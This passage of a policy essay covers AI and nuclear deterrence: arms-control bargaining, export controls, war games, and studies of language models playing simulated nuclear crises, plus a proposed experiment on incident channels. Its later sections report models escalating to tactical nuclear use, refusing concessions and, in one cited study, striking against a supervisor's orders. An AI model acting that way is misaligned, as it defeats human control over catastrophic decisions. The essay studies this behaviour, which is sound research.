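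Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two reactors and half a million tonnes of fuel oil a year if it froze its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted about eight years. North Korea then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. A state that can spend 5 on an alarming AI programme and receive 20 for stopping it gains 15 by starting one. A payer can reduce this temptation by offering the same benefits to every state that accepts the limits, including those that never threatened to build the system. That makes the offer more expensive, and the companies that own most of the computing power would want compensation.

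### Missile defence and arsenal size

Russia and China may care more about American interceptors than about American software. They have objected to missile defence for decades because it might stop the few of their missiles that survived an American first strike. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented Russia's new nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon drone, as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The United States could offer to cap its interceptors if Russia gave up such weapons and kept nuclear launch under human control.

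The United States would bear most of the burden, giving up some protection against smaller arsenals such as North Korea's. The arrangement would also reward Russia for a weapon it built partly to gain leverage. The two sides would carry different risks, because Russia could count interceptor sites by satellite but Washington couldn't check a promise about Russian software. It could instead ask Russia for a physical limit, such as taking some missiles off high alert.

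Linking issues can also prevent a deal that both sides would have accepted on its own. At Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Ronald Reagan would confine research on missile defence to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Early in 1987 Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the package, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty that December. Human control over nuclear launches may be similar. If the nuclear powers want it anyway, tying it to limits on interceptors or warheads could only delay an agreement.

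Limits on arsenal size suit a linked deal better when fear of AI is driving the build-up, because a country that expects software to find its launchers has a reason to build more of them. If the United States promised not to track missile submarines, or accepted a cap on the weapons that could destroy mobile launchers, it might be less dangerous for China to promise to cap its arsenal. China rejects formal talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so the United States would probably have to offer unequal limits, which American advocates of a build-up would oppose. Russia would also have to accept a cap.

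### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In theory it could relax these controls if China accepted limits and tighten them if China refused. China values the chips enough to find the offer attractive. But relaxing the controls would strengthen a rival more directly than any other inducement discussed here, because the chips could speed up the Chinese military programmes that the United States worries about.

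It is also hard to make such an offer believable. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again that summer. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In return, the US government would receive 25 per cent of the revenue, but no military restraint from China. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington may loosen the controls without any concession from them, and may tighten them again whatever they promise.

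Tighter controls hurt at first but lose force as the target builds its own industry. They may also make a preventive attack more likely if the target thinks it is being strangled. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders expected their reserves to run out within about two years and attacked in December. The comparison is loose, because a shortage of chips would not stop a navy from sailing. But in the threshold model, if controls convince a laggard that it will never catch up, they raise p, its estimate of the chance that the leader will dominate it.

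Chip controls can still delay a rival, but they are less suited to bargaining unless the government imposing them states one narrow condition and sticks to it. Easing limits on chips for civilian data centres that accept monitoring would be a better exchange than easing all chip limits in return for a general promise about human control.

### Reputation and pressure from other states

The United States and Russia seem to face few consequences for opposing popular resolutions. The United States went from voting yes to voting no on military AI within a year, and Russia delayed the Geneva conference over the choice of a verb. China is more careful and abstained when the other two voted no, perhaps because it presents itself as a partner of the developing countries that supported these texts. Those countries could ask China for a specific commitment, such as a published policy on human control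 that covers warning software as well as the decision to launch.

Allies have more practical leverage over Washington. American missile warning relies on radars in Britain and Greenland, and the host governments could ask for assurance that an officer will check any warning before it reaches the president. But an ally that pressed too hard might risk its own protection, and Britain shares many of Washington's views and has voted with it on nuclear command. A private request about a particular radar would be more realistic than a public ultimatum.

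States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate one outside the CCW, without the major powers, as Løvold recommends. Such outside pressure works best on weapons that armed forces can do without. Campaigners took this route for landmines in 1997. The United States never joined that treaty but largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for many years. That restraint weakened as the threat grew. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. According to the United Nations, the treaty banning nuclear weapons had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed.

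### Do limits bind only the scrupulous?

Sceptics of limits have a good historical case. The Soviet Union joined the convention banning biological weapons in the 1970s, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its size mainly from defectors. A democracy with a free press and an inquisitive legislature would have found a similar programme harder to hide. If military software is harder to detect than a laboratory, a country that complied could give up an advantage and never learn that its rival had kept one.

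Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban did the United States less harm than one might expect. Richard Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, because his advisers thought them of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. Governments can apply the same test to AI by asking whether a limit would serve their interests even if a rival ignored it. Human control of nuclear launch meets that test for the United States, which has little to gain from an automatic trigger whatever Russia does. The sceptics are right about a ban on target recognition, which would leave a country at a serious disadvantage if its rival cheated.

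They also argue that military advantage keeps the peace. If Chinese leaders believe that American drones would sink an invasion fleet, they are less likely to attack Taiwan and risk a nuclear crisis. A treaty that took those drones away could make war more likely.

That argument is sound for weapons that stop an invasion, but not for an advantage that lets one side destroy the other's nuclear forces, which gives the weaker side a reason to fire early. The same undersea drone may do both jobs. Negotiators could allow the drone but bar it from the waters where missile submarines patrol, though the United States would then lose some chances to hunt Chinese attack submarines.

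Arms control talks can also speed up what they are meant to restrain. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out a rush of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962, before they banned all but underground testing in 1963. A government that expects a ban on some AI system by 2028 may hurry to field it before then. A temporary freeze during the negotiations would reduce that temptation, but only for systems that other states can see.

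## How can analysts test whether a change in incentives works?

Analysts have to test these changes indirectly, because even decades without a nuclear war would be weak evidence that a measure had worked. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of getting through 30 years without one would rise only from 74 to 86 per cent. Analysts can use different indirect methods to answer different questions.

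| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Which way a change pushes, given stated assumptions | The real payoffs, or how likely war is |
| Historical comparison | Whether real forces behaved differently after a change | Usually, whether the change was the cause |
| Survey experiments | Whether one detail alters what people say they would do | What they would do under pressure |
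| War games with people | How people reason, misread signals and react to each other | How often the same thing would happen in a real crisis |
| Simulations with language models | How particular AI models behave in a set situation | How governments behave |
| Budgets, exercises and doctrine | Whether a state seems to be changing its posture | What it does in secret, or intends |

### Models, history, surveys and indicators

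The threshold formula helps identify the crises in which a measure would matter. If a measure raises a government's threshold from 0.20 to 0.40, it prevents an attack only when the government's estimate of p lies between those figures. A government with a lower estimate would have waited anyway, and one with a higher estimate would still attack. The formula can't show how often crises produce estimates in that range.

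Historical cases involve real decisions but rarely allow a fair comparison. Dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships seem to have become rarer after the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, but relations between the two governments also improved. Britain didn't sign a similar agreement with Moscow until 1986, so a historian could compare how Soviet ships treated the British and American navies between 1972 and 1986. If dangerous encounters with British ships fell just as much, the 1972 agreement probably had less effect than the American record suggests. However, Soviet captains who had learned to keep clear of American ships may have kept clear of British ones too, in which case the comparison would understate the agreement's effect.

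Survey experiments make comparisons fairer by randomly assigning respondents to versions of a scenario that differ in one detail. Schwartz and Horowitz used this method to study automated threats. These experiments can reach hundreds of people at modest cost, but respondents usually answer alone and within minutes, and no opponent reacts to their choices.

Budgets and exercises can show whether a state is acting on a promise. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, studies the research budget and assesses what the spending might mean for deterrence. The absence of nuclear decision-making from more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests is a similar indicator, though a secret project wouldn't appear there. Doctrine is harder to interpret because governments write it partly to frighten their rivals. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*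 (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that public statements systematically overstate a state's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

### War games with people

In a war game, people play the leaders of rival states and face the consequences of their choices over several rounds. Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie, a war-gaming specialist at Berkeley, think games are valuable for showing how and why players reach their decisions, as well as what they decide. Games can also produce events their designers didn't expect.

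In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014), the Chinese side moved its DF-31 missiles out of their bases to protect them. The American side took this as a show of resolve and sent missile submarines to sea. China then moved its own missile submarines into the Bohai Sea, this time as a signal, but the Americans received no intelligence about the move. A notification agreement might have prevented both the misreading and the missed signal. The simulation can't show how common such mistakes are, but it gives analysts a specific failure to test for.

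RAND's 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a war game to explore what happens when both sides have AI and autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Wong and colleagues describe the work as exploratory, so these findings are ideas for further testing. With one game and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons.

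The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to make that comparison in early 2023. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national-security experience. The players led a fictional country, Green, whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was threatening one of Green's allies. Some players, chosen at random, received an estimate of how much Purple relied on AI, while the others learned only that Purple used it. Purple followed a script that ended with conventional strikes on Green's warning radars, satellites and ports.

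Knowing what Purple's AI could do made no statistically significant difference to how players handled the opening crisis, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the last round, players who didn't know what the AI could do chose a stronger conventional attack. If that result is real, sharing some information about military AI could make a crisis safer.

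The game was too small to establish whether AI had an effect. With about 15 people in each group, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 50 percentage points, for example between 25 and 75 per cent, so they could easily have missed smaller effects. The one positive result may also be due to chance. Even if AI had no effect, six independent comparisons would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States.

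The nationality of war-game players matters because people may project their own country's thinking onto a rival. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a war game by George Mason University's National Security Institute, the team playing China attacked two Taiwanese-held islands when it faced an AI-run US National Security Council that seemed anxious to avoid confrontation. It backed down against a human council that seemed readier to fight. This suggests that restraint can look like weakness, but Americans played the China team, and Chinese players might have acted differently.

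### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play through a simulated crisis hundreds of times in a few hours, but the idea of replacing human players is much older. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes a split at RAND in the 1950s between mathematicians, who hoped games could make international politics predictable, and social scientists, who wanted to study judgement. Early attempts to replace people with computer models produced more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons.

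*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI players directly. It gave 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advised the US president, with 21 possible actions over two moves. In the first move, teams set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, whose accuracy and crew training varied between teams. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused militia casualties, and China was either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo.

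China's behaviour affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This suggests that changes a rival can see may affect a crisis more than technical improvements do, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect from the improvements.

Three language models then played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams. GPT-3.5 matched the experts statistically on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Their simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. Whether the instructions described every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. An analyst would therefore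 learn very little about cautious or reckless presidents by asking these models to imitate them.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented nations, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. Developers have long since replaced those models, but Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 newer ones with similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

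Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated a more elaborate crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers over 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which didn't have to match its action. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

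Both sides at least threatened nuclear use or raised their nuclear alert in 95 per cent of games. Individual models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of the games they played. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule moved an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

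The result most relevant to incentives is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This fits the idea that leaders take more risks when waiting means certain defeat. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models asked for advice in 151 scenarios. Specialists wrote the scenarios, and the real country each model was advising varied. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended a threat. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options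 most often when advising North Korea.

These figures look far lower than Payne's, partly because they are rates per answer and Payne's are rates per game. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers. A player with that chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn would use them at least once in about 25 per cent of 15-turn games. That is still well below Payne's 64 to 86 per cent, so the design of the crisis, or the way models respond to an opponent over time, must also matter.

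In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI models escalate in simulations because of how the simulations are designed. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the models set their own goals and write their own moves. The models found ways out of the crisis, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the instructions told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the model receives a goal and whether it picks its moves from a menu.

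The language used in a test can affect a model's recommendations. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

### AI advisers and governments

These tests are useful to a defence ministry considering using a language model for advice. For instance, all five runs of the same question produced the same choice in only 43 per cent of Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts. An official who asks once could mistake one of several possible answers for the model's consistent answer. Repeating the question reveals the inconsistency, but it can't show which answer is wise, and a model may be consistently wrong.

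The tests also leave out the person receiving the advice. To measure how much a model's advice influences officials, researchers would have to give it to some of them, chosen at random, and see how many changed their minds. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some would, although AI Frontiers doubts that political leaders would follow a machine's nuclear advice against their own judgement.

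The tests show much less about states. Panda and Reddie argue that language models playing war games provide data about language models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. Models learn from writing that focuses more on threats and resolve than on backing down or accepting defeat, so their tendency to escalate is unsurprising. League and Dawson accept that such games reveal more about models than about people, but think they are still worth running because people and AI may make future decisions together.

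A simpler experiment shows the appeal and the weakness of using models to test theories about states. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, with payoffs ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. War broke out in 65 per cent of the 80 basic games. That figure fell to 42.5 per cent when players could send each other non-binding messages, but rose to 81.3 per cent with three players and to 100 per cent when players knew in advance which round would be the last.

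All these changes are in the direction that theory predicts, but the models' training data probably included the theory. The models may also be a poor guide to reassurance. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites research in which language models did well at self-interested games but worse than people at a game that required coordination. The stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, is also a coordination game. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the results apply to states and recommends using such experiments to generate hypotheses, which seems the right use for them. Researchers can also use a model's misunderstandings of a scenario to find confusing wording before they spend money on human players.

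### A study of an incident channel

To test whether an incident channel makes governments less willing to escalate, researchers could adapt the second move of Lamparth's game to the earlier example of a drone collision. Participants would play the government whose frigate was hit.

Researchers test the hypothesis that escalation falls by at least 15 percentage points when an agreement requires the drone's owner to call within an hour and withdraw its other drones. They randomly assign each participant to one of four groups, whose briefings are otherwise identical.

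| Group | What participants learn an hour after the collision |
|---|---|
| No agreement | The owner has said nothing |
| Call only | The owner has called, as an agreement requires, and blamed a software fault |
| Call and withdrawal | The owner has called and withdrawn its other drones, as an agreement requires |
| Broken promise | An agreement requires both steps, and the owner has taken neither |

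The participants should be serving or former officers and officials from at least two nuclear-armed states. Each plays alone, because a study with hundreds of teams would need thousands of experts. Real governments decide in groups, so a few teams should also play the same scenario so researchers can record how discussion changes the result.

Participants choose among six responses, from waiting to striking the rival's naval bases, or write in their own. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish which responses count as escalation, such as any attack or any increase in nuclear alert. Participants also estimate the chance that the rival is about to attack (p), which shows whether the channel works by lowering that estimate or in some other way. The researchers use the call-only group to test whether people discount an excuse that an attacker could also offer.

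The main result has to include broken promises, since a channel that goes unanswered may make matters worse. Suppose 50 per cent of participants escalate with no agreement, 25 per cent after a call and withdrawal, and 65 per cent after a broken promise. If innocent owners comply 80 per cent of the time, the overall rate with the agreement is

0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 65 = 33 per cent

That is 17 points lower than with no agreement. On these figures, the channel would reduce escalation if innocent owners complied more than 37.5 per cent of the time.

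With 140 people in each of four groups, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an overall fall of 15 points. The total of 560 is more than twice as many experts as Lamparth and colleagues recruited, so researchers would probably need help from several countries' staff colleges. Detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

The hypothesis fails if the results rule out a fall of 15 points. Overall rates of 50 per cent without the agreement and 48 per cent with it would rule that out, because the margin of error (at 90 per cent confidence) is about 9 points. A fall of 10 points would be inconclusive. The researchers should also publish these rules in advance, so that nobody can defend a favourite policy afterwards by choosing a different outcome measure.

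Success would show only that people respond as intended to a call on the channel, not that a rival would make one. To learn whether a rival would call, analysts would need records from the real channel, such as how many test calls each side answered and how quickly.

### Comparing candidate changes

To compare measures that work differently, analysts can first identify the incentive each one changes, because a measure that lowers p is little help to a government whose main problem is vulnerable forces. They can then score each measure on the size of its effect, the burden on the adopter, whether it works without a partner, how hard it is to evade, and its side effects. Several people should score the measures separately before discussing their reasons, since a group may otherwise follow its most senior member.

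The example below compares protected command links with the incident channel, for the government in the earlier counterforce example (f = 10, a = 40, threshold 0.20). It assumes that protected links would cut a to 15, which would raise the threshold to 0.40. Scores run from 1 to 5, and 5 is always best.

| Criterion | Protected command links | Incident channel with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive moved | The gain from striking first (a) | The believed chance of attack (p) |
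| Size of effect | 4: threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40 in any crisis | 3: p falls from 0.31 to 0.05, but only after an incident and if the owner complies |
| Cost to the adopter | 2: duplicate networks are expensive | 4: staff, a secure line and the temporary loss of some drones |
| Works alone | 5: yes | 1: no |
| Hard to evade | 5: there is no promise to break | 3: an attacker can lie, but must withdraw drones it needs |
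| Few side effects | 4: a rival may see preparation for a nuclear war | 3: silence raises p to 0.67 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

The total depends on the weight given to each criterion. Here the links still score higher unless cost is weighted more than four times as heavily as each of the other criteria, so the ranking is fairly robust to disagreement about weights. It is less robust to changes in the assumed value of a, which nobody can measure directly. If the links reduced a only to 35, the threshold would rise to just 0.22, and the collision would still provoke an attack.

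Adding scores can also favor a measure that achieves almost nothing. Such a measure could score 1 for effect and 5 for everything else, which would give it 21 points and put it ahead of both. Analysts should therefore discard any measure with a negligible effect before adding scores. They should also record the kind of evidence behind each score, so that a guess doesn't look as solid as an experimental result.

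Analysts should score combinations of measures as well as single measures, because adding a second good measure can make the outcome worse. In this example, a government with protected links and no channel would wait after the collision, because p is 0.31 and its threshold for attacking is 0.40. If it also had a channel and an innocent owner failed to use it, p would rise to 0.67 and the government would attack.
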